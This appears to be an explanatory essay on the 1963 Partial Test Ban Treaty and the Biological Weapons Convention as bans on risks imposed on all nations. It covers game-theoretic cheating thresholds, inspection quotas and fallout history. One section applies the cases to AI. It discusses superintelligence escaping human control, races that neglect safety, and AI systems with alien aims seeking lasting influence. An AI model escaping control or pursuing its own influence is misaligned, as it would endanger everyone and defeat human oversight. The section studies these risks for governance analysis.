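# The Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as bans on risks imposed on every nation

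## How one state's activity can endanger every state

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 are Cold War agreements in which states gave up activities that could harm people far beyond their borders. Nuclear tests in the open air spread radioactive dust around the world. Germs grown as weapons could escape and infect people in countries that were not at war. Both treaties remain in force. The original parties to the test ban moved their tests underground, but the Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention for about two decades.

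The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it took effect that October. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground explosions remain legal if no radioactive debris crosses the border of the state that sets them off. Most countries have since joined, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water*, but France and China never signed. A broader 1996 treaty would also ban underground tests. It is still not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, including the United States, China and Russia, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

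The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any they hold or turn them to peaceful purposes. *Biological Weapons Convention*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists 189 parties. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of such weapons, which left governments free to make and store them.

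Both treaties address a *globally imposed risk*, a danger that one actor's activity creates for all countries, including those that neither agreed to it nor gain from it. Fallout is the clearest example. A government that tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere kept the military benefit for itself, but debris from the tests of a few powers reached every region of the world. Biological weapons fit the definition less neatly. A laboratory that grows anthrax mostly endangers its neighbours, because anthrax does not normally pass from person to person. Smallpox is contagious, so a laboratory that grows it endangers everyone, but the danger is a small chance of enormous harm, whereas fallout was a small harm that was certain to occur.

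A state can defeat a ban openly or secretly. A *holdout* refuses to join and openly continues the banned activity, as France did when it stayed out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty and kept exploding bombs in the atmosphere. A *covert violator* joins but secretly continues the activity, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention. Everyone can see a holdout, but to find a covert violator, the other parties need *verification*, the means by which they learn whether each of them keeps the treaty. Comparing a suspicious tremor with the records of known earthquakes is one form of verification.

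Verification is meant to deter would-be violators and build confidence among the parties as well as detect violations, according to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. A United Nations working paper divides the process into monitoring, technical analysis and a final judgement on whether a state has complied, and treats that judgement as partly political. Good data may therefore not settle a case if governments have reasons to interpret it differently.

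A state can monitor others without their permission through *national means*, its own instruments working from outside their territory, such as an aircraft that collects dust over the ocean downwind of a test site. An *on-site inspection* is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place where they suspect a violation, such as the site of a tremor that might have been an earthquake or an underground bomb test. The Partial Test Ban Treaty relies only on national means. The Biological Weapons Convention provides for no routine inspections, but parties may consult one another or complain to the UN Security Council. The Council has never opened an investigation under the convention, and any of its five permanent members can veto one, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*.

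Biology is also hard to police because much of it is *dual use*, meaning that the same equipment or knowledge serves both peaceful and forbidden purposes. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon. Nuclear explosions had this problem too, since engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with them. The test ban's negotiators banned every nuclear explosion in the three environments, whatever its purpose, because without extra controls nobody could reliably tell a peaceful one from a weapon test. A comparable rule for biology would have closed the vaccine industry. The convention allows defensive research and gives its parties a right to take part in the exchange of equipment and materials for peaceful ends. Governments still disagree about that right. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that at talks in August 2026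 some states pressed for easier access to biological materials and know-how, while others defended their power to refuse transfers.

### Barrett's account of mutual restraint

Such treaties are meant to produce what the economist Scott Barrett calls global public goods. A public good is something that one person can enjoy without using it up and that nobody can easily keep from others. Whiteside (2009), in a review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, gives the classic example of a lighthouse, which guides every ship whether or not its owner paid. Each shipowner would like somebody else to pay, so the lighthouse may never be built. Countries face the same problem with global public goods, and there is no world government to tax them.

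Barrett sorted these goods by what it takes to supply them. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everybody. Eradicating polio requires every country to succeed, because the disease can spread again from the last place that harbours it. Climate change depends on all countries' total emissions. The relevant type here is mutual restraint, in which states supply the good by refraining from something. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) covers it in a chapter titled "Mutual restraint: agreeing what states ought not to do". AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the long-term course of AI, reprinted Barrett's table comparing the types, which lists bans on nuclear testing as an example of mutual restraint. The table does not list biological weapons under that type, but the Biological Weapons Convention clearly belongs there.

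Restraint doesn't require countries to raise money or negotiate how much each will pay, as they do for a vaccination campaign. Barrett's table identifies enforcement as the hard part and lists treaties, norms and customary law as the tools. A norm can restrain states even without inspectors. For example, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though nuclear powers have fought countries that had none.

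Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, thought that Barrett stretched the idea of a global public good too far by including bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement. Many people have no opinion on those techniques, and some would welcome them. Anomaly proposed separating outcomes that people everywhere actually want from outcomes that they ought to want according to some moral theory. Air without fallout clearly belongs to the first group. A halt to some line of AI research might not, because people disagree about both the danger and what they would be giving up.

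Barrett's category also combines two kinds of harm. Fallout adds up bomb by bomb, so each state that stops testing makes the air somewhat cleaner even if France and China continue. A contagious weapon is more like polio, in that one failure anywhere can be enough to endanger every state. The test ban could therefore prevent much of the harm even if some states refused to join, while a ban on contagious weapons has far less room for holdouts.

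### The temptation in numbers

A small model with illustrative figures shows why states want such a ban and also want to break it. Two rivals each gain 10 units of security from testing and lose 10 when the other tests. Each test also harms every country, including the tester, by 1. The payoffs to either rival are as follows.

| | The other rival abstains | The other rival tests |
|---|---|---|
| This rival abstains | 0 | −11 |
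| This rival tests | 9 | −2 |

If the other side abstains, a government gains 9 by testing and 0 by abstaining. If the other side tests, the government loses 2 by testing and 11 by abstaining. Testing is better by 9 in both cases, so a government will test whether it trusts its rival or fears it. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both governments test and each loses 2, although each would have lost nothing if both had abstained.

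When both rivals test, each loses 2, all of it from fallout, because the 10 it gains from its own test cancels the 10 it loses from the other's. A ban is therefore worth 2 to each rival. It is also worth 2 to each bystander, which loses 1 per test and gains nothing. If there are 100 bystander countries, a single test gains the tester 10 but causes total losses of 112: 1 to the tester, 11 to the rival and 100 to the bystanders. The tester weighs only its own loss of 1 against its gain of 10.

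After both rivals sign a ban, one of them might consider testing in secret. It gets 9 if nobody notices. If the rival finds out, the only consequence in this example is a return to mutual testing, which leaves both at −2. With a chance of detection *p*, the cheating state can expect 9(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 9 − 11*p*, compared with 0 for keeping the treaty. Cheating therefore has the higher expected value unless *p* is at least 9/11, about 82%.

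That standard is demanding because the punishment is so mild. A cheat who is caught only returns to the situation before the treaty. If sanctions reduce the cheat's payoff by a further 7, the threshold drops to one half. The threshold also drops as the shared harm grows, so governments that fear the activity itself need less policing to avoid it. If each test does damage *h* to every country, the threshold is (10 − *h*)/(10 + *h*), which is one third at *h* = 5.

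The threshold helps explain why diplomats could spend years negotiating the number of inspections. Suppose a hidden underground test looks like any of nine ambiguous earthquakes in the same year, and a visit to the right place always exposes it. Three visits, chosen at random among the ten tremors, would catch the test 30% of the time, and seven would catch it 70% of the time. Soviet and American negotiators stuck at three and seven visits a year, respectively, in the early 1960s. In this example, neither number would deter the cheat, because deterrence would take nine visits.

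Mathematicians worked on this problem at the time. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, modelled an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of events, such as tremors under a test ban. In the set-up as *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes it, the inspected side can count the inspections. It could wait until the inspector has used them up, so the inspector has to keep the timing unpredictable, and a quota deters less than its size suggests. Von Stengel, Zamir and their co-authors (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, dated the first phase of such research to 1961 to 1968, when studies concentrated on inspecting a nuclear test ban.

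The simple model understates the temptation to cheat by assuming immediate detection, when a state caught after ten years has already had ten years of advantage. It also overstates the temptation by leaving out reputation and the value of future dealings, which give a government reasons to keep its word that do not appear in a single round of payoffs. The model's main lesson has some historical support. CNA's *Working with the Adversary*, a study of three Cold War episodes including the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, found that nuclear cooperation between great powers lasts better when cheating is hard to conceal and when leaders take a long view and do not see relative gains as relevant. This finding agrees with the model's arithmetic, but three episodes are weak evidence for a general rule.

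In a 1998 paper, Barrett argued that the main obstacle to international cooperation is deterring free riders, which stay out of a treaty, not making its parties comply. The model suggests that this is right when a breach would be as visible as an open refusal to join. A state that openly refuses the ban can expect its rival to go on testing too, and gets −2. Visible cheating offers no more than that, so the main task is to get states to join. But a state that cheats secretly gets 9 until it is discovered. Barrett's view therefore looks doubtful where laboratories can hide the work, as they can with biological weapons.

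### Why the cases interest people who study AI

Some researchers fear that *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could escape human control and cause human extinction. If they are right, a company or government that builds it imposes a risk on every country, much as the nuclear testing powers did. AI Impacts applied Barrett's scheme to this prospect in 2016. It classed the technical work of making such a system safe as something one country might do for all, like asteroid defence, and the temptation to seize the benefits for one nation as a problem of mutual restraint. It warned that fear of a rival's success could start a race in which developers neglect safety. AI Impacts assumed that governments would lead the development, but so far companies have led it, a complication that neither Cold War treaty had to deal with.

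Actors that do not care whether the world is destroyed can use strategies that cautious actors cannot copy. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He examined the idea that whatever plan an AI with aims unlike ours might use to gain lasting influence, a similarly sized group of humans could use a matching plan and gain about as much. If that holds, people who start with most of the world's resources should be able to keep most of the influence. Recklessness was one of the ways he thought it might fail. Suppose a reckless laboratory and a cautious one have equal staff and equipment. Only the reckless one will run an experiment that promises a decisive lead but has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone.

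Christiano did not think this was a big deal, and added that a majority can stop a minority. This reply has force because nearly everyone wants to go on living, and if those people also hold most of the world's wealth and arms, they have the motive and the means to forbid the experiment. Christiano was also writing about AI systems with alien aims. Human developers who are indifferent to survival must be rare, and a reckless actor is more likely to be one that gives too little weight to the shared danger. Even so, Christiano assumes that the majority knows what the minority is doing and will act in time. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai suggested that if humans cannot count on matching such AIs, it might make more sense to work on something else, such as getting the world's governments to coordinate to prevent them from arising.

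Governments have tried before to coordinate against dangers that one state can impose on all the others. Parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty could usually detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, whoever set it off, but France and China went on testing there anyway. Most parties to the Biological Weapons Convention complied with it, but the Soviet Union still ran a biological weapons programme for about two decades.

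## How fallout led to the 1963 test ban

A nuclear explosion in the air turns the whole bomb into hot, radioactive gas. If the fireball touches the ground, it vaporises soil or coral as well. As the cloud cools, the radioactive atoms condense onto particles. Where the particles land depends on their size and how high they rose. Coarse grains fall within about a day, downwind of the explosion. Fine dust from a small bomb drifts around the world for a few weeks until rain washes it out. A hydrogen bomb throws much of its debris into the stratosphere, above the rain, where it can stay for a year or more and spread over most of the globe. The cloud from Yankee, an American test in the Pacific in May 1954, rose about 25 miles in roughly ten minutes, according to an official photograph caption in Burr's *The Test Ban Challenge* (2010).

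Strontium-90, which forms when uranium or plutonium atoms split, caused the most alarm. It takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity, so a year or two in the stratosphere barely weakens it. It settles on pasture, cows eat it with the grass, and some of it passes into their milk. Because strontium chemically resembles calcium, children who drink the milk build it into their growing bones and teeth, where it keeps irradiating the bone and marrow and raises the risk of leukaemia and bone cancer. Iodine-131 also reaches people through milk, but it collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so it does most of its harm in the first weeks after a test.

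### Castle Bravo, milk teeth and the death toll

Fallout became a worldwide political issue because of one American test, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 28 February 1954. The testers expected about 8 megatons and got 15, roughly a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents with commentary, includes a military study from May 1954. The study found that a bomb of this size contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger life. Fallout reached Marshall Islanders on nearby atolls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. Radiation contributed to the death of one of the fishermen.

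On 2 April India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. President Dwight Eisenhower saw some merit in the idea, mainly because it could help America's image. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told the National Security Council in May. Among Americans, support for a test ban rose from 20% in 1954 to 63% in 1957. The chemist Linus Pauling organised a petition against testing that more than 9,000 scientists in 43 countries signed, including 219 from the Soviet Union. Soviet researchers were finding about as much strontium-90 in the west of Russia as American researchers found in the eastern United States.

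The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that built America's bombs, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health and attacked its critics. According to Burr and Montford, its own internal studies were meanwhile raising questions about strontium-90 in food. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, and the physicist Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, argued that Americans received harmlessly small doses. This was hard to disprove. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*, the United States tested so often in the open air partly because people could then only guess at the damage to public health.

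The Baby Tooth Survey replaced some of the guesswork about children's exposure to fallout with measurements. Scientists and citizens in St. Louis, Missouri, started it in December 1958 and asked parents to send in their children's shed milk teeth, with details such as the date of birth. A milk tooth takes up most of its calcium, and so most of its strontium, before birth and in the first year of life, so a tooth shed at about six or seven still holds a record of that period. The researchers grouped teeth by year of birth and measured the strontium-90 in each group. The first results, in November 1961, showed levels rising steadily among children born in the early 1950s. Later results showed about 50 times as much in children born around 1963 as in those born before large-scale testing.

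This delay limits how much the survey could have contributed to the treaty. American opinion had shifted before the survey began, and the children with the highest levels still had their milk teeth when the treaty was signed. In the two years before the treaty, the survey probably helped to sustain an existing fear and make it concrete for parents.

The number of people killed by fallout is still uncertain. A study by two American government health agencies, completed in 2001, tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Nobody can identify the victims, because a cancer caused by fallout looks like any other and more than half a million Americans die of cancer every year. Researchers have to estimate the dose people received and multiply it by a risk per unit of dose, derived largely from people exposed to far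 more radiation, such as the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If very small doses do less harm than this method assumes, the true figure is lower.

The figure also leaves out the rest of the world. In 1958 the Soviet weapons designer Andrei Sakharov estimated that even a "clean" one-megaton bomb, with no debris from split atoms, would kill 6,600 people over 8,000 years, because the explosion turns nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. Atmospheric tests by all countries eventually totaled more than 400 megatons. At Sakharov's rate, carbon-14 alone would kill over 2.6 million people. He assumed a future population of 30 billion, however, and with 10 billion the total falls to about 900,000. Both totals are rough and depend on the same proportional rule. Deaths spread thinly over so many generations would not be detectable in any country's statistics.

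### What instruments could detect

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did too. It had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin one, so President Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a gimmick. But his science advisory committee disputed the Atomic Energy Commission's claim that nobody could police a ban. Eisenhower had set up the committee in the White House after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957.

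That spring a government panel under the physicist Hans Bethe examined what the United States could already detect by national means. An Air Force report to the panel, attached to Lay's *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (1958), describes a ring of stations around the Soviet Union. Microphones picked up the pressure wave from an explosion, seismometers the tremor, and radio receivers the electromagnetic pulse. The receivers also recorded millions of lightning flashes, whose signals looked much the same. Radioactive dust then showed whether the explosion was nuclear. The network could identify Soviet or Chinese air tests of 10 kilotons or more with 90 to 100% reliability. It could detect underground explosions of that size just as reliably, but analysts could not tell whether they were nuclear.

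Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides study the problem together, and they met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Herbert Scoville, a CIA official who had served on Bethe's panel, described the conference for the agency in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. He wrote that the Soviet delegates tended to make detection look easy and the Western ones to make it look hard. When measurements contradicted a Soviet Nobel laureate's theory, the laureate suggested that the measurements must be faulty. The Western side wanted about 650 control posts around the world to detect underground tests as small as one kiloton, while the Soviet side thought 100 would be enough. When they settled for detecting tests of five kilotons or more, the Western estimate fell to between 160 and 170 posts and the Soviet one rose to 130. Near the end, the Soviet delegation accepted the Western number.

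The experts concluded that this network of about 170 posts, along with ships and aircraft, could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton and identify 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Each year, between 20 and 100 tremors of five kilotons or more would still be impossible to identify as earthquakes or bombs without inspecting the site. The Soviet delegates eventually accepted the principle of such inspections. The report left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when to send inspectors.

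Scoville came away believing that the Soviet Union did not plan to cheat. Its delegates had pressed for a more sensitive system than the West proposed, which would make little sense for a government planning secret tests. Scoville expected Moscow to abandon a moratorium openly rather than risk being caught in a violation, and three years later it did.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and to negotiate a permanent ban. Talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. Before then, all three governments hurried through as many tests as they could, including at least 54 American and 14 Soviet tests in September and October.

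The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* concludes that no moratorium was actually in effect by August 1961, although people often say that the Soviet Union broke one that year. Eisenhower had extended the American pause to the end of 1959 and then let it lapse, promising only to announce any new tests in advance. The Soviet Union had said it would refrain from testing as long as Western states did, and France exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The three negotiating powers had still informally refrained from testing for nearly three years when the Soviet Union resumed, giving about a day's notice.

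The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin. It carried out 30 atmospheric tests within 60 days, including one of at least 50 megatons, the largest man-made explosion ever. American scientists later concluded that Soviet weapons laboratories had probably worked at full capacity throughout the pause in testing, while American ones had been fairly idle. The American ambassador in Moscow thought the Soviet military wanted more advanced warheads that needed less nuclear material. President John F. Kennedy ordered underground tests within two weeks and atmospheric ones from April 1962. According to Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, a record.

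### Why they could not agree on inspections

The Geneva talks had run into trouble long before the tests resumed. In January 1959 the American delegation announced that, according to new data from underground tests, bombs were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Soviet side took this for a trick to prevent an agreement, but the Air Force had by mistake greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Because the work was highly classified, no one found the error for several years, as Burr and Montford explain.

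American scientists then worked out how a country might cheat on a ban by muffling its underground tests. An explosion in a huge underground cavity passes much less of its energy into the surrounding rock, so distant seismometers record a far smaller tremor. Eisenhower's science adviser said that a 100-kiloton bomb might register as only half a kiloton. To catch tests that small, inspectors would have to investigate about 1,715 tremors a year. Hiding even 10 kilotons would take a cavity of about a million cubic metres, but the method still gave opponents of a ban a respectable argument, and Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible.

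The United States responded in February 1960 by proposing to leave out small underground tests, those registering below magnitude 4.75, which then meant about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted on condition that both sides suspend the small tests for some years, and Eisenhower agreed to a shorter pause. The main issues left were the length of that pause and the number of on-site inspections, which the leaders were to settle at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

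After that the negotiators argued mostly about how many inspections each country would have to accept in a year.

| | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | about 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | open to negotiation | none |

The figure of 20 came from a plan to visit a fifth of the unidentified tremors, which American officials expected to number about 100 a year. A single hidden test would have a 20% chance of being visited, but a weapons programme usually needs several tests. Suppose a government hides five tests among 100 tremors, and a visit always exposes a test. Twenty random visits would catch at least one test about 68% of the time, and three visits about 14% of the time. By 1962 an American research programme called Vela had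 found fewer confusing tremors in the Soviet Union than officials had feared. This made a lower quota easier to defend, because ten visits among 50 tremors give about the same odds as 20 among 100.

An inspection would not always expose a test, however, because the debris from a deep explosion stays underground. Inspectors might have to search several square miles for old mine shafts and then drill hundreds of feet for a sample. The American side therefore cared about what inspectors could do on site as well as how often they could go. James Goodby, an American negotiator, recalled in interviews published by ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomacy, that his side asked the Soviet delegates to describe an inspection before settling on a number. He thought Washington might accept five inspections if inspectors had enough freedom, but the Soviet side refused to discuss what an inspection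 would involve.

Kennedy also needed two thirds of the Senate to vote for any treaty. Goodby and most of his colleagues doubted that the Senate would ratify a treaty with only three inspections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, feared secret Soviet tests and opposed stopping American ones.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought the inspectors would be spies, and he had reason to. Eisenhower had said privately that one attraction of inspections was getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, and in 1962 the Soviet security service caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had given Britain and the United States important military secrets. Khrushchev also wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". If American planners overestimated Soviet strength, secrecy helped the Soviet Union even if it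 never cheated.

A misunderstanding made it harder to agree on inspections. Khrushchev offered two or three in December 1962 because he believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four would be enough. Dean denied saying so, and the American interpreter supported his account. Washington then asked for more inspections than Khrushchev had offered. Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had already used up his political influence with his colleagues to make the offer.

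Five inspections looked like the natural compromise, and Kennedy had privately authorised an official to settle for that number. According to the National Academies, however, neither leader felt politically secure enough to propose it. I doubt that agreeing on five would have produced a comprehensive ban in 1963. The quota got the attention because it was easy to state, but the two sides also had not agreed on how an inspection would work or how many automatic seismic stations, known as black boxes, to put on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union would accept three, and the United States wanted eight to ten.

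### A ban that needed no inspectors

None of these problems applied to tests in the atmosphere. Alexander Akalovsky, the interpreter who had backed Dean, told ADST that nobody needed to inspect the site of an open-air test because there would be fallout. The dust that harmed people in other countries also gave those countries evidence of the test. Once the negotiators set underground explosions aside, they could rely on national means of detection and no longer needed inspection quotas, black boxes or an international control commission.

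Eisenhower had already proposed an atmospheric test ban in April 1959, as had Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in September 1961. In August 1962 the American and British governments put forward a draft treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Khrushchev turned down all three offers, and in 1959 he called the idea a "dishonest deal". His government objected that testing would continue, but it also had a more selfish reason to refuse. By 1962 the United States had carried out 89 underground tests and the Soviet Union only two, so a ban that allowed only underground tests favoured the United States, which had more experience with them.

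Macmillan did much to keep the negotiations alive. Goodby, who wrote most of the 1962 draft with his colleague Thomas Pickering, used to pass ideas to the British embassy in Washington. The embassy sent them to Macmillan, who put them to Kennedy. Goodby may have overrated this channel because he ran it himself, but other records also show Macmillan repeatedly pressing for a compromise. In the spring of 1963 he urged Kennedy to send a special envoy to Moscow, and Khrushchev agreed to receive one.

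Kennedy announced the mission on 10 June in a speech at American University in Washington. He called for an easing of the Cold War and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. Khrushchev praised the speech warmly, and on 2 July he said he would accept a ban in the three environments. He also withdrew his offer of inspections.

Averell Harriman, the American envoy, arrived with instructions to try for a comprehensive ban first. At the opening meeting on 15 July, Khrushchev ruled out even one inspection, saying he didn't trust Western promises not to spy. Meanwhile, the Americans had tried to telephone Soviet geophysicists they knew who would have had to work on an underground ban, but nobody answered. The negotiators turned to the limited treaty and finished it in ten days. Its text was close to the 1962 draft.

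The negotiators spent part of the talks on how a state could leave the treaty. Khrushchev thought any sovereign state could withdraw from a treaty without a clause saying so, but the U.S. Senate would not ratify this one without such a clause. The United States, with China in mind, wanted the clause to mention nuclear explosions by other countries. The Soviet foreign minister objected, and the negotiators agreed to allow withdrawal over "extraordinary events" that endangered a country's supreme interests.

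### China, West Germany and the Cuban missile crisis

Khrushchev changed his mind in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the two powers close to nuclear war. Both leaders wanted a visible sign of better relations, and a test ban was the only arms control agreement near enough to completion to provide one quickly. Fallout does not explain the timing, because it had already worried the public for nine years.

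Kennedy also feared that nuclear weapons would spread. In March 1963 he warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had estimated in 1962 that up to 16 countries would be able to build them within ten years but that only a few would do so, most likely China and Israel. McNamara pointed out that a country can build a simple bomb without testing it but cannot be sure that it works. He therefore expected a comprehensive ban to hinder the spread and an atmospheric ban to have a "more limited" effect, as Burr reports. The Kennedy administration still thought an atmospheric ban was worth trying.

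China worried Kennedy most. His advisers hoped that a treaty would isolate Beijing and press it to stop its nuclear programme, and they discussed joining the Soviet Union in military action if it did not. Harriman had instructions to sound out Khrushchev about this, but Khrushchev showed no interest and said that China would be "more restrained" once it had the bomb. Still, he was quarrelling bitterly with the Chinese leadership, which was holding its own talks in Moscow that month, and he had reason to make China look like the country that refused to cooperate. At a reception, the wife of the Soviet foreign minister told the American ambassador that the treaty would allow China to be called to account when it first tested. Despite the treaty, China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

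Soviet leaders were more afraid of a West German bomb. The United States had proposed a fleet armed with nuclear missiles that European allies would help to run. American officials saw this as a way to stop the Germans wanting bombs of their own, but Soviet leaders considered it a first step towards giving them some. In 1958, State Department analysts had written that Soviet leaders probably regarded a test ban as "a relatively cheap way" to keep a fourth country from getting the bomb. West Germany signed the treaty, although its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, complained that the United States had not consulted him.

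Each side could also believe that the treaty would help it militarily. McNamara assured Kennedy in 1962 that the United States led in nuclear technology and could keep testing underground under an atmospheric ban without worrying about Soviet cheating. The Soviet Union had just completed two enormous series of atmospheric tests and was ahead in very large bombs.

### What the Joint Chiefs obtained

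The Joint Chiefs could have defeated the treaty by testifying against it in the Senate. In April 1963 they were still arguing that the United States could keep its superiority only by testing energetically in all environments. In August they agreed to support the treaty on four conditions: the United States would run an aggressive programme of underground tests, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests at short notice, and improve its ability to monitor other countries. Carl Kaysen, who had helped to negotiate the treaty in Moscow, later said their support had come at a "high price".

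The third condition made sense after 1961, when the Soviet Union had come out of the moratorium far better prepared than the United States. The government kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready for atmospheric tests until 1993, which cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion in total, according to Burr and Montford. The first two conditions had a greater effect on the arms race. They gave the military a permitted substitute for most of what atmospheric testing had supplied, so the treaty did little to slow the development of new weapons.

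Teller and the head of the Strategic Air Command still opposed the treaty. They argued that without atmospheric tests the United States could not be sure its missile silos would survive an attack, and could not develop a good defence against missiles. But more than 60% of Americans supported the treaty in late August and fewer than 20% opposed it. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September.

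### How much of this was due to fallout

The treaty's text alone does not show that concern about fallout caused the ban. The treaty bans the explosions that spread fallout abroad and allows those that do not, as a public health measure would. But negotiators who cared only about verification would have drawn nearly the same line, because the tests that contaminated other countries were also the ones those countries could detect. The treaty also bans tests in outer space, which would have added little fallout to milk. This suggests that health was not the only consideration.

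The behaviour of governments also counts against the simple explanation that fallout led to the ban. By 1961 and 1962, the public already knew about strontium-90 and the first results from the milk teeth were coming out, but the United States and the Soviet Union tested more heavily in those years than ever before. Kennedy disliked adding to the fallout but authorised the American tests. In the American records, officials who favoured a ban discussed world opinion, China and the Soviet Union's relative strength much more than cancer.

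World opinion on nuclear testing, however, was largely about fallout. In 1958 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether refining nuclear weapons was worth the "moral isolation of the United States", and Eisenhower overruled the Atomic Energy Commission to begin the testing moratorium. Dean believed that public opposition would force the United States to give up atmospheric testing within four years even without a treaty. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later called public campaigning a primary reason for the president's efforts. In the Soviet Union, where voters could not remove their leaders, nuclear scientists including Sakharov pressed Khrushchev on the health effects of testing.

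I think fallout got the negotiations started and made them politically hard to abandon, while the missile crisis and the quarrel with China explain much of the timing. I doubt there would have been a treaty in 1963 without fallout. A comprehensive ban would have served the other motives better, but the two sides had failed to agree on one, and only fallout gave them a strong reason to settle for a partial one.

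Later events support this. Once the superpowers moved their tests underground, there was less of the fallout that had put strontium in children's milk. Public pressure for a comprehensive ban also declined, as Kimball and Boese point out, and governments did not complete one until 1996. The arms race continued, although many campaigners had wanted to stop that too.

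## Who kept testing after 1963, and what leaked

The radiation dose that people received from fallout peaked in the year of the treaty and then fell quickly. *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (UNSCEAR 2000), from the UN's scientific committee on radiation, puts the world average at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and below 0.006 in the 1990s. Even at its peak, fallout added less than 5% to the 2.4 millisieverts or so that the average person receives each year from rocks, cosmic rays and other natural sources, but it mattered because some three billion people received it.

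The treaty was only partly responsible for the drop. The superpowers had finished their last atmospheric series by the end of 1962, and doses would have fallen after any pause as the dust settled and the short-lived atoms decayed. But the pause that began in 1958 had ended in the heaviest testing ever. This one lasted, and none of the three original parties has openly tested a bomb in the air since.

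Nuclear testing became more frequent after the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed in 1963. Wikipedia's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reports 499 tests by all countries in the 18 years before the signing and 436 in the ten years after it, so the average rose from about 28 a year to 44. Most of the later tests took place underground. The totals below come from *Is it Safe?* (Casey-Maslen, Østern and colleagues, 2025), a study for the charity Norwegian People's Aid.

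| | Tests in the air, under water or in space | Underground tests | Last known test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 839 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 496 | 1990 |
| Britain | 33 | 24, all counted in the American total | 1991 |
| France | 50 | 160 | 1996 |
| China | 23 | 22 | 1996 |
| India | 0 | 3 | 1998 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 2 | 1998 |
| North Korea | 0 | 6 | 2017 |

There were 1,528 underground tests. UNSCEAR's total is 1,876 because it counts every charge separately, and testers sometimes set off as many as eight at once. This saved money, but it also made the tests harder for distant seismometers to detect. The underground explosions released about 90 megatons in total, compared with 440 for those in the atmosphere.

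### Why France and China stayed out

France exploded four bombs in the open air in Algeria by 1961, then began testing underground there. Its president, Charles de Gaulle, wanted a nuclear force that did not depend on Washington. He saw the treaty as a way for countries that already had hydrogen bombs to keep their lead. Kennedy offered to discuss technical help that might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary, but de Gaulle turned him down.

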